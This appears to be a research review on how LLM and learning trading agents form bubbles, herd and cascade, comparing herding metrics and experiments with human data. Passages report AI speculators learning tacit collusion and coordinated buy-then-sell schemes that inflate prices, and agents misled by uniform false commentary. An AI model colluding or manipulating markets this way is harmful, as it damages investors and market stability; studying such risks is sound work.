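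The human bubbles took almost 16 periods to reach their peak, and the price then halved in about three. The bubbles of o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B formed in about seven periods, and the price then took between seven and 14 to halve. Only o3's bubbles burst as fast as the human ones, and they formed in half the time the human ones took. An alarm tuned on the human groups would have about half as long to react to most of these models.

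A bubble's growth rate is another measure of its suddenness. If the price's excess over fundamental value grows by 5 per cent per period, the same as the interest rate, everyone's forecasts can come true and the share is as good an investment as cash. Saxena and colleagues call a bubble speculative if its excess grows significantly faster than that. By this test, all of o3-mini's bubbles and 80 per cent of the human ones were speculative, but only 17 per cent of o3's. The o3 figure is probably low because the test uses only the part of the rise before the first slowdown, which often left too little data to reach significance. o3's averages imply that the price climbed from roughly 110 to 810 in eight periods, which means its excess grew by about 40 per cent per period, far above the 5 per cent threshold.

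The human averages for shape come from five bubbles. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber provide a larger sample, in which 24 groups each played three rounds of a similar forecasting market. By their rule, 21 groups had a bubble in the first round, and all 24 had one in both the second and third. The bubbles also came earlier in the later rounds. Experienced people may therefore produce bubbles sooner than the first-timers in Saxena and colleagues' comparison.

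Kopányi-Peuker and Weber also ran 25 groups in a market where people traded the asset themselves. The fundamental value was the same as in the forecasting market, but instead of booming and then crashing, prices often rose and stayed high, so there was little crash to measure. A difference in the shape of bubbles between people and LLM agents is therefore informative only if both took part in the same kind of market.

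The size of human bubbles varies even more. Weitzel and colleagues varied how much cash traders had in experimental markets. When the cash was worth about as much as the shares, the median RDMAX was 0.09 for finance professionals and 0.33 for students. With ten times as much cash, it was 1.08 for professionals and 4.98 for students. In the two designs that encouraged bubbles, a quarter of the professionals' markets and 58 per cent of the students' markets met the study's definition of a bubble.

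Markets with identical rules can also differ widely. In nine such markets in Huber and colleagues' data, RDMAX ranged from 0.59 to 6.32, with a median of 0.75 and a mean of 1.71. One extreme market accounts for much of the gap between the median and the mean. A population of LLM agents can therefore look more or less calm than people depending on which human market or which average it is compared with.

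### Markets that mix different models

Except for Qwen3-32B, each model either always formed a bubble or never did. When Saxena and colleagues gave the six seats to six different models, the outcome was no longer consistent, even though the 50 runs differed only in their random seed. Of the six, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think form bubbles on their own. R1-Llama and Gemma don't, but they misprice the asset slightly. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash keep the price at or near 60.

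| Outcome | Runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Bubble, turbulent mainly in the first half | 15 |
| Bubble, turbulent mainly in the second half | 6 |
| Bubble, turbulent in both halves | 5 |
| No bubble, but some turbulence | 9 |
| No bubble, calm throughout | 15 |

A bubble formed in 26 runs. In six of those, the first 25 periods, half the run, were relatively calm and gave little sign of a bubble. Outcomes also varied at two lower settings of temperature, the parameter that controls how random the models' answers are. Bubbles formed in 11 of 20 runs at one setting and 7 of 17 at the other. None of these came late, which may mean that late bubbles need more randomness to start.

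The two models that stay near 60 on their own must have changed their behaviour. If both had kept forecasting 60 while the other four forecast the maximum of 1,000, the average forecast would have been about 687 and the price about 657. Actual prices went well above that.

Saxena and colleagues measure how far agents err together by splitting the squared forecast error into two parts. The common error is the squared difference between the average forecast and the actual price. The dispersion error is the average squared difference between each forecast and the average forecast. Suppose three agents forecast a price of 110, three forecast 130, and the actual price is 100. The average forecast is 120, so the common error is 20² = 400. Each forecast is 10 from the average, so the dispersion error is 10² = 100. The two errors add up to 500, the mean squared error of the six forecasts, and the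 common error is 80 per cent of that.

In the mixed market, the agents ran on six different models and couldn't see each other's forecasts, but the common part still made up 41 per cent of their error. In single-model markets, the common part was larger than the dispersion for all the models that formed bubbles except o3-mini, which was one of five. Dispersion was larger for most of the models that didn't form bubbles. Copies of the same model disagreed with each other, except for copies of Gemini-3-Flash. This split measures how much of the error the agents shared, but it doesn't identify the cause.

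### One advanced model among five trend-followers

Saxena and colleagues also added a single GPT-5 Mini or Gemini-3-Flash agent to a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. The added agent first forecast 60, then switched to following the trend when that earned it little. Every run produced a bubble, but its shape depended on which model was added.

| Sixth agent | Time to form | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
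| Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 |

GPT-5 Mini gradually shifted from relying on the fundamental value to extrapolating. Gemini-3-Flash quickly began to base its forecasts on predictions of what the other agents would forecast. It sometimes cited the price formula, which was not in its prompt, so the experiment may have been in its training data. Gemini-3-Flash earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with about 390 for the Qwen3-14B agents in the same markets and 320 for GPT-5 Mini.

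Saxena and colleagues conclude that Gemini-3-Flash made the market more volatile and GPT-5 Mini made it less volatile. The averages they give support a narrower claim, that bubbles became more sudden with Gemini-3-Flash and slower with GPT-5 Mini. A bubble with a shorter half-life also leaves the price wrong for less time, which could be an improvement for someone who cares about total mispricing.

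Weitzel and colleagues found that skilled participants had a more reassuring effect in markets of human traders. When four professionals and four students traded together in a market with plenty of cash, prices were about as accurate as in markets with professionals only. Professionals made up half of the mixed market, a larger proportion than the single advanced model did in the forecasting market, but the incentives probably matter too. A trader who knows that a share is overpriced can sell it and keep the money. In the forecasting market, if five agents forecast 1,000 and the sixth insists on 60, the price is still 806 and the sixth earns nothing. The rules reward predicting the crowd, so joining the bubble was the sensible choice. This experiment can't show whether advanced models would calm a market in which they could profit from selling.

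### Stress that comes often or lasts long

For real assets, RDMAX, amplitude and crash size all require an estimate of the fundamental value. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) measure stress using only returns. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, to train three types of trading agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. All three types received a reward for returns relative to risk. The "rational" type also received penalties for volatile returns and frequent trading, the "manipulator" received a bonus for trading often, and the "herd-follower" received a bonus for buying after rises and selling after falls.

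An hour counts as stressed if the agent's strategy loses more than 2 per cent, and consecutive stressed hours form an episode. The herd-followers had the most episodes, but these were short, while the manipulators had the fewest and longest. The ranking of the agents therefore depends on whether it uses the number of episodes or their length.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. Aldridge and colleagues judged episode length by eye from charts, trained most configurations once, and evaluated about 1,750 hours per asset. More importantly, each agent traded separately against recorded prices that its orders could not change, so the results measure each strategy's losses, not the instability that such agents would cause together.

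The follow-up paper *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) examines that difference in theory. In the paper, a herd-follower sells after every fall. If it can hold a full position, half a position or nothing, and sells half a position at a time, it is out of the market after two stressed periods. Its own episodes therefore can't last longer than that, whatever effect its sales have on the rest of the market.

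Aldridge models a market in which each return combines random news with a push of fixed size from the agents. Herd-followers push in the direction of the last move, and arbitrageurs push against it. If the push equals one standard deviation of the news, a fall in the herd-followers' market has an 84 per cent chance of leading to another fall, so a run of falling prices lasts 1 / (1 − 0.84), or about 6.3 periods on average. In the arbitrageurs' market, the chance is 16 per cent and the average run lasts 1.2 periods.

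Both markets have the same volatility, and the price falls in half of all periods in both. They differ in the length of their runs, which someone would miss by only counting bad periods or measuring the size of price moves. This is a strong argument for measuring duration as well as size, at least in a market that resembles the model.

The cryptocurrency data only partly match the model. Hours in which the whole market fell by more than 2 per cent did cluster. Episodes lasted 1.09 to 1.13 hours on average, compared with 1.02 to 1.04 if such hours had been independent. But successive hourly returns were almost uncorrelated, which rules out a strong push in either direction over the sample as a whole. Aldridge attributes the longer episodes to volatility clustering (the tendency of large moves, up or down, to follow one another), which the model leaves out.

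Episode length also does not measure how far prices fall. All three cryptocurrencies had their worst hour at the same time, on 10 October 2025, when the price of one fell by about 28 per cent. A count of stressed hours gives that hour the same weight as one with a loss of 2.1 per cent.

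## Are the agents herding, or reaching the same answer independently?

The herd-followers in Aldridge and colleagues' experiments bought after rises because their training rewarded it. LLM agents that all buy in the same hour may not be following any such rule. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) defines herding as disregarding private information to follow the market. But agents can also buy together because they read the same news, their models learned the same habits in training, or they have learned to coordinate without communicating. The remedy depends on the cause, since hiding other agents' trades would stop imitation but wouldn't help agents that share a faulty news feed.

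Two early recommendations can be enough to start imitation. Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, gives the example of analysts who decide one after another whether to recommend a stock. Each sees the earlier recommendations and receives a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. The first two get good signals and recommend buying, which raises the probability that the stock is good from 50 to 70 and then to 84.5 per cent. The third gets a bad signal, but this only lowers the probability to 70 per cent, so she recommends buying anyway. An information cascade has begun, in which everyone after her recommends buying whatever their own signal, so their recommendations add no information about the stock. If the stock is bad, there is a 9 per cent chance that the first two signals are both wrong and start the same cascade.

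Now suppose the first two analysts had relied on the same AI tool. Their two recommendations would contain only as much information as one signal, so the third analyst's bad signal would bring the probability back to 50 per cent. If she doesn't know about the shared tool, she will follow them anyway. Shared information and imitation can therefore reinforce each other.

The best way to distinguish herding from independent agreement is to change one condition and repeat the experiment. This is rarely possible in real markets, so investigators need records of how each agent reached its decision.

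| Possible cause | Experiment to test for it | Useful records in a real market |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Hide the other agents' actions | Each decision's inputs, with times |
| Shared information | Give the agents different news | Each decision's inputs, with times |
| Shared training | Replace some agents with other models | Model versions and settings |
| Tacit coordination | Make one agent break ranks and see whether the others retaliate | Messages between agents, to rule out an open agreement |

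*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends ten kinds of records, including these. None of the studies of LLM trading agents it reviews recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

### Counting buyers and sellers

The standard measure of herding uses only trades. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny introduced it in 1992, and economists call it LSV after them:

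LSV = |b/n − p| − E|B/n − p|

Here b is the number of buys among n trades in a stock, and p is the expected share of buys without herding, usually the average over all stocks in the same quarter. The second term, which corrects for chance, is the average gap that would arise if each trade were independently a buy with probability p, where B is the number of buys in n such trades.

If 70 of 100 agents buy and the expected share of buyers, p, is 0.5, the gap between the actual and expected shares is 0.20. Agents choosing independently would produce an average gap of 0.04 by chance, so LSV is 0.16. If 7 of 10 agents buy, the gap is still 0.20, but the average gap from chance is 0.12, so LSV is 0.08. Lakonishok and colleagues found an average LSV of 0.027 for US pension funds, which they interpreted as 52.7 per cent of managers trading an average stock in one direction and 47.3 per cent in the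 other.

*Measuring Mutual Fund Herding* (Frey, Herbst and Walter, 2014) shows that the correction subtracts too much when agents do herd. If each agent has a 70 per cent chance of buying, the true tilt is 0.20, but the average LSV is 0.16 with 100 agents and 0.09 with 10. The measure can therefore rise just because more agents trade. The paper cites a study that found less herding among foreign investors in South Korea during the 1997 crisis, but those investors also traded less, so the decline is hard to interpret.

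Their own measure uses squared gaps and avoids this bias. If 70 of 100 agents buy, a similar calculation gives √[(20² − 25) / (100 × 99)] = 0.19, where 20 is the gap between 70 and the 50 buyers expected by chance, and 25 is the variance in the number of buyers that chance would produce.

The main objection is that neither version identifies why agents trade alike. If 100 agents independently read that a company has faked its accounts and 90 of them sell, LSV is 0.36, even though no agent copied another. Economists call this "spurious herding". Trading restrictions can also make agents appear to herd, because agents that own no shares and can't sell short can only buy.

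A laboratory market with a single asset adds two problems. First, the average share of buys over all stocks equals that one stock's share, so the first term is always zero. The experimenter has to take p from somewhere else, such as the average over all periods. Second, every share one agent buys is sold by another. If one agent sells a share to each of nine others, 9 of the 10 traders are buyers and LSV is 0.28, even if no agent is herding.

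### Measuring the spread of returns

Analysts who can't see individual trades can look for herding in prices. Frey and colleagues trace this approach to work by Christie and Huang in 1995. It looks for herding across the whole market, usually with the cross-sectional absolute deviation (CSAD):

CSADₜ = (1/N) × Σ |Rᵢₜ − Rₘₜ|

Rᵢₜ is the return of asset i in period t, Rₘₜ is the market's return and N is the number of assets. The spread normally grows in proportion to the size of the market's move, because some shares react more strongly than others. If traders buy or sell everything indiscriminately during large moves, the spread should grow more slowly or even shrink. The test therefore fits a curve,

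CSADₜ = c₀ + c₁|Rₘₜ| + c₂Rₘₜ²,

and treats a significantly negative c₂ as evidence of herding.

| Market return | Returns of four shares | CSAD |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1%, 1.6%, 2.4%, 3% | 0.70 |
| 6%, normal reactions | 3%, 4.8%, 7.2%, 9% | 2.10 |
| 6%, indiscriminate buying | 5%, 5.5%, 6.5%, 7% | 0.75 |

The points from the first two rows lie on a straight line through zero, so c₂ is zero. If the third row replaces the second, the curve bends down and c₂ is about −0.06. A real test would use hundreds of days of data.

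Like LSV, CSAD can mistake a shared reaction to news for herding. A surprise cut in interest rates can raise all share prices by similar amounts, and the smaller spread in returns would look like herding. The test also assumes that, without herding, the spread would rise in a straight line with the size of the market's move. If agents all rush into one share, its return moves away from the market's and the spread increases, so the test can miss the most concentrated herding.

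The laboratory markets described so far have only one asset, so experimenters can't calculate CSAD for them. They can instead measure how much the agents differ from one another, as Saxena and colleagues did with forecasts.

### The effective number of agents

Similarity matters because it stops individual errors from cancelling out. Suppose each of N agents' actions has variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents is ρ. The variance of their average action is then

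σ² × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ].

The first part shrinks as the population grows, but the second doesn't. For independent agents, the variance would be σ²/N. The effective number of agents is how many independent agents would produce the same variance as the actual population:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If 1,000 agents' answers have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.3, the effective number of independent agents is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.3), or about 3.3. Adding agents can never raise it above 1/ρ.

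| Correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

In a large population, even a correlation too small to notice between two agents can have a large effect, so a low LSV does not mean the effect is small. If each agent's probability of choosing one side is 0.027 above one half, and the favoured side varies at random, the correlation between any two agents is 4 × 0.027², or about 0.003. Yet 1,000 such agents would count as only about 256 independent agents. With a tilt of 0.20 instead of 0.027, the correlation is 0.16 and 100 agents count as about six.

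The effective number does not detect errors that stay constant. If a share is worth 60 and every agent values it at 72 plus some independent noise, the correlation is zero and the effective number of 1,000 agents is 1,000. Their average valuation is very stable but 20 per cent too high. Correlation measures also have a weak record of forecasting damage, as a later section explains.

### Similarity that doesn't correct the price

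Correlation between trades isn't necessarily bad. If a share is too cheap, sensible agents will all buy it, and their agreement helps the price recover. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, by Ross, So and colleagues, therefore splits each action into two parts:

action = λ × gap + remainder

The gap is the fundamental value minus the price, and λ measures how strongly the agent usually responds to it. If the gap is 20, λ is 1.2 and the agent buys 30 shares, 24 count as correcting the price and the other 6 are the remainder. In a large population, the remainders cancel out unless they are correlated across agents.

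Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios, which differed in the gap, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part explained by the gap, and correlated what was left for all 21 pairs of models.

More capable pairs of models had more strongly correlated remainders, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. Capability and a variable for whether the two models had the same developer together explained 58 per cent of the variation between pairs using MMLU-Pro and 48 per cent using Chatbot Arena. Having the same developer made no significant difference.

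The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021. Ross and colleagues calculate that averaging over any number of such models can't reduce the variance below 0.010, which they call the risk floor. The ratio of the two figures is 2.1, so by the formula above, even an unlimited number of these models would count as only about two independent ones.

This is good evidence that the models responded alike, but weaker evidence that they shared errors. The remainder includes everything the gap doesn't explain, so the correlation also rises if several models respond sensibly to the same analyst's view. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a remainder can be well reasoned. Steadier answers could also explain part of the link between capability and correlation, since an erratic model's remainders will correlate less with other models' remainders. Because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs,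 the pairs are not independent observations.

The finding about developers is weaker still. The models included two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so at most four pairs shared a developer, which is too few to rule out a substantial effect. Several models were also small, such as Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-5.4 nano, though the list included Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Separating shared training from shared circumstances

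Ross and colleagues also split the remainder's variance by source. One part is shared by agents from the same model family, another is shared by all agents, and the rest is specific to each agent. Suppose these parts are 3, 2 and 5, for a total of 10. Two agents from the same family have a correlation of (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5, and two from different families have a correlation of 2 / 10 = 0.2. A population from one family can never count as more than two independent agents, while one spread over very many families can count as up to five.

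Comparing the two correlations roughly separates the effects of shared training from those of shared circumstances, which neither LSV nor CSAD can do. But it probably understates the role of training, because different companies train on overlapping data, and any habits that all their models pick up from it would count as an effect of shared circumstances.

In the market simulations, the largest shared component of the agents' behavior came from their identical starting portfolios. Agents ran out of cash or shares at about the same time and then reacted in similar ways, which an experimenter could easily mistake for herding.

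Mixing models removes only the agreement that comes from sharing a model family. Nagaraj and Lee make the related argument that agents that react to each other can herd even if they run on different models. They suggest dividing the agents into groups that face separate environments, or designing protocols that don't make agents defer more to each other under stress.

### When everyone reads the same false commentary

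Pricing improved as LLM agents replaced random traders in Ross and colleagues' simulated markets. The markets ran for 100 rounds, during which the asset's value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When all the traders were LLM agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, had the largest average error, 2.10, because it responded least strongly to mispricing. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite responded most strongly and had an average error of 1.33.

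In a second experiment, every agent received eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, the LLM agents still tracked the value better than the random traders. When all eight claimed that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, the average pricing error rose with the share of LLM agents. In a market with only LLM agents, the error was five to seven times that in a market with only random traders.

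The direction of the agents' trades explains why. Every order moved the price towards the asset's value when the commentary was generic, but with the false commentary only 68 per cent of Gemini's orders, 54 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's did. When the value jumped, making the asset cheap, many agents concluded that it was overpriced and sold.

LSV would have been misleading here. The market with generic commentary worked best, but all the agents that traded in a given round were on the same side, so LSV would have been at its maximum (with p at 0.5).

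The experiment shows that false information can turn helpful agents into harmful ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of giving every agent the same false information. To do that, Ross and colleagues would need a comparison in which agents receive different false comments, some too optimistic and some too pessimistic. The commentary also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so part of the result may come from agents following that instruction. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain because each condition had only three runs and each market contained only one LLM.

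### Do LLM agents ignore their own information?

Hansen and Lee tested AI agents for herding directly. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader sees the earlier trades and receives a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. Before learning the signal, the trader states what they would do if it were good and if it were bad. A trader who would buy in both cases is ignoring the signal, and is herding if most earlier trades were also purchases. Unlike LSV, this method distinguishes herding from similar trades based on similar private information.

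In one version, everyone knows there has been news about the asset. The price properly reflects earlier trades, and traders always do best to follow their own signals. In the other, the market maker who sets the price isn't sure there has been any news. He gives each trade a 14 per cent chance of coming from an informed trader, whereas informed traders know the chance is 95 per cent. The price therefore moves too slowly, so after several purchases a trader can profit by buying even with a bad signal.

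Hansen and Lee used four LLMs (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro) and averaged their results. The table gives the percentage of decisions of each type.

| Decision | People, news certain | LLMs, news certain | People, news uncertain | LLMs, news uncertain | LLMs told when herding pays, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow both signals | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 | 18.7 |
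| Follow one signal, otherwise don't trade | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 | 21.9 |
| Same trade after either signal | 19.0 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 0 | 59.5 |
| – with the majority (herding) | 4.9 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 | 47.4 |
| – against the majority | 8.9 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 6.6 |
| No trade after either signal | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Trade against both signals | 3.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

(In the remaining same-trade decisions, earlier purchases and sales were equal. Hansen and Lee estimated the split for people by simulation.)

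The LLM agents never herded in the two basic versions, and people herded in only about 5 or 6 per cent of decisions. Much of the difference between agents and people in how often they followed their signals came from people who chose not to trade or traded against the majority. The models also varied widely around the average. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed both signals in 98 per cent of decisions, while Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro did so in under 40 per cent, less often than people.

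The agents avoided herding largely because they ignored the trading history. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would buy on the good signal and sell on the bad one. With the earlier trades taken into account, the expected values were 96 and 83, so the agent should have bought either way.

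After Hansen and Lee told the agents when herding would be profitable, the agents herded in 47 per cent of decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units. No firm could give its agents such exact advice, because nobody knows the best decision in a real market. But firms will probably train trading agents to maximise profit, so the low rate of herding may not last.

Hansen and Lee then simulated longer markets based on these decisions. With agents that knew when to herd, the median pricing error fell to zero faster than with the basic agents, but the average error didn't fall to zero. After 100 periods, the error was at most 0.13 in three-quarters of the simulations. In the worst one, it was 99.99 because a cascade had started from wrong signals. Reporting only the median would leave out the runs that matter most for stability.

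Agents that rarely herd can still behave alike. In the version with uncertain news, the LLM agents followed their signals in 97 per cent of decisions, so two agents with the same signal would nearly always make the same trade. The experiment gave traders separate signals, but if they had shared one news feed, the whole population could have made the same trades without any herding.

Shared training can also lead agents to the same answer independently. When Hansen and Lee used red for good signals and green for bad ones, Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way every time, apparently because it associates green with good news. In a market full of Claude 3.5 agents, all of them would have traded the wrong way, even if none had seen the others' trades. Claude 3.7 wasn't affected, so newer models may be less prone to this mistake.

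All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and the result may not carry over to other tasks. In a song-recommendation experiment described in the next section, LLM agents herded more than people did.

### Speculators who lead the trend-followers

Agents that learn by trial and error can move together for other reasons. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Sophia Kazinnik describes agents that had to decide whether to withdraw their money from an investment fund, knowing that early withdrawals by others would reduce the payoff from staying. Some used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the payoff it expects from each action in each situation and updates it after every attempt. These agents tended to withdraw together, even when staying would have been better, because staying occasionally paid nothing and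 they learned to avoid it. LLM agents made better decisions on average, but were less predictable as a group because they formed different expectations of each other.

The Q-learning agents had learned the same wrong lesson, but such agents can also learn to coordinate. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators with private information about an asset. If all of them trade aggressively, they compete away their profits. The agents learned, without communicating, to trade less aggressively, and earned more than they would have under competition.

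*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) identifies two reasons why agents held back from aggressive trading. When prices contained little random noise, agents held back because trading aggressively would move the price past a threshold and trigger aggressive trading by the others. When prices were noisy, they held back because a few bad experiences had taught them to avoid aggressive trading. Only the first mechanism involves retaliation. Researchers can't distinguish the two from profits alone, but they might be able to by forcing one agent to trade aggressively.

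A follow-up paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), adds trend-following investors and lets the speculators plan ahead. It reports that the speculators learn to buy together, which attracts the trend-followers and inflates the price, and then to sell together at a profit. They can also do the reverse and push the price too low. Such a plan is hard to sustain because once a large bubble has formed, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others. If no large bubble appears, it is also hard to punish a speculator that abandons the plan. The speculators still find strategies that work, again without communicating, and make the market much more fragile when trend-following is strong.

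A herding index could easily be misleading here. Suppose there are 50 speculators and 50 trend-followers, other traders take the opposite side of their orders, and p is 0.5.

| Phase | Speculators | Trend-followers | Buyers among those trading | LSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | buy | wait | 50 of 50 | 0.44 |
| Climb | buy | buy | 100 of 100 | 0.46 |
| Peak | sell | buy | 50 of 100 | −0.04 |
| Crash | sell | sell | 0 of 100 | 0.46 |

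At the start, the index is high because of the speculators, who are acting on private information and aren't following anyone. At the peak, the speculators are selling their overpriced shares to the trend-followers and the index falls below zero, so someone watching only the index might conclude that the danger had passed.

The idea is older than AI. Aldridge credits De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann with showing that rational speculators may amplify trend-following. To detect feedback of this kind, Aldridge argues, a regulator needs serial statistics, which compare successive periods. One example is the variance ratio, which divides the variance of two-period returns by twice the variance of one-period returns. A ratio above 1 means price moves tend to continue. The ratio could reveal the climb and the crash, but not which agents caused them.

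Goldstein considers the simulations credible evidence about real markets because the algorithms can't distinguish a simulated market from a real one. That supports the claim that the agents would learn the same way in both, but the simulated market also has to resemble a real one, and the evidence for that is weaker. As Goldstein notes, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they can't yet check whether speculators in real markets behave like the simulated ones.

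## How can a runaway cascade be measured where there is no price?

Agents that recommend songs, vote on answers or review papers don't set a price, and nobody can calculate the fundamental value of a song. Experimenters instead run the same agents without letting them see each other's choices, and use the result as a benchmark. The gap between this benchmark and the result when the agents can see each other's choices replaces mispricing as the measure.

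The method comes from Music Lab, an online experiment with 14,341 people that Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The experiment divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the success of the others varied widely between worlds.

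### The same experiment with 168,480 agents

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted Music Lab for 13 LLMs. They generated 48 new songs, so that the models were unlikely to know them from training, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. The agent picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four songs to recommend. Each recommendation raised the song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

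| Condition | Worlds per model | Agents per world | List of titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Random order, no counts |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Random order, with counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Sorted by count, with counts |

The agents in a world all ran on the same model, and each acted once. They exchanged no messages and affected one another only through the counts and, under strong influence, the order of the list.

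### The measures, with two songs

Suppose there are only two songs. The table gives each song's share of all recommendations in the independent world and in two influence worlds.

| World | Song A | Song B | KL divergence | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0.1 |
| World 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.23 | 0.4 |
| World 2 | 10% | 90% | 0.55 | 0.4 |

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a world has moved from the independent one:

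KL = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is song i's share in the influence world and qᵢ is its share in the independent world. For World 1, the result is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23. A song that nobody recommended in the independent world would make the result infinite, so Hashemi and colleagues first add half a recommendation to every song's count.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality between songs:

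Gini = Σ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2K

The sum covers every ordered pair of songs, and K is the number of songs. The result is 0 if all songs have equal shares, and at most 0.5 with two songs or 0.98 with 48. Worlds 1 and 2 have the same Gini even though different songs won.

Unpredictability is the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all songs and all pairs of worlds. Between Worlds 1 and 2, both songs' shares differ by 0.8, so unpredictability is 0.8. If both worlds had ended at 90 to 10, it would be zero, even though both would be far from the baseline. Unpredictability therefore measures only differences between worlds, while KL divergence also reflects any bias that agents acquire together in every world.

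To measure self-correction, the experimenter calculates the rank correlation between the songs' new recommendations and their totals in the independent world for each half of a run, then subtracts the first half's correlation from the second's. Say song B gets 80 of the first 100 recommendations in a third world, but only 45 of the next 100. The ranking is the reverse of the independent one in the first half (a correlation of −1) and matches it in the second (+1), so the change is +2. B still leads by 125 to 75 overall, so including the earlier recommendations in the second half would hide the change. With 48 songs, the changes are much smaller.

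### When should a cascade correct itself?

van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, gives a condition. A population can stay locked on an inferior option only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least equal to its share of past choices. Suppose 15 per cent of people would choose an option on their own, but 95 per cent of the first 100 happen to choose it. If the next person's probability is halfway between these figures, at 55 per cent, the option's share falls. It then continues to fall towards 15 per cent.

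The weight that people put on earlier choices, 0.5 in this example, acts as the loop gain. If it is below 1, the error eventually dies out, but this can take very long because each new choice changes the total by less than the one before. With a weight of 0.5, the excess over 15 per cent halves when the number of choices has quadrupled. With a weight of 0.9, the number of choices must grow about a thousandfold. An experiment with 720 agents per world can't distinguish such slow correction from none, so Hashemi and colleagues don't claim that the cascades would never have corrected themselves.

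### How the models compared with people

Every model's recommendations moved significantly away from its independent baseline under both levels of influence. Mean KL divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

Unpredictability averaged 0.024 under strong influence. With 48 songs, this means that about 57 per cent of recommendations would have to switch songs for two worlds of the same model to match, compared with about 7 per cent for random halves of the independent world. Models without reasoning, which don't work through the problem in text before answering, were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable than people on average, and three of the five (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence.

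| Measure | Influence | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in Gini over independent world | Weak | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| | Strong | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Correlation with independent shares | Weak | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| | Strong | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of first 30 agents' shares with later shares | Weak | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| | Strong | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

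The evidence that LLM agents herd more than people is strong for models without reasoning, which did worse than people on every measure. For reasoning models, the evidence depends on the measure. Their KL divergence was higher on average than the human figure, but their Gini coefficient rose less than it did for people, and their shares stayed at least as closely correlated with the independent shares as people's did.

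This may be partly because the models' choices were already concentrated on fewer songs in the independent world, where the average Gini was 0.53 for reasoning models and 0.19 for people. KL divergence is very sensitive to songs with a tiny baseline share. A song that rises from 0.1 to 10.1 per cent adds 0.47 to the sum, while one that rises from 2 to 12 per cent adds 0.22. I would therefore put more weight on unpredictability, which compares influence worlds with each other.

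 The two kinds of comparison agree on the models without reasoning, so that part of the result doesn't depend on the choice.

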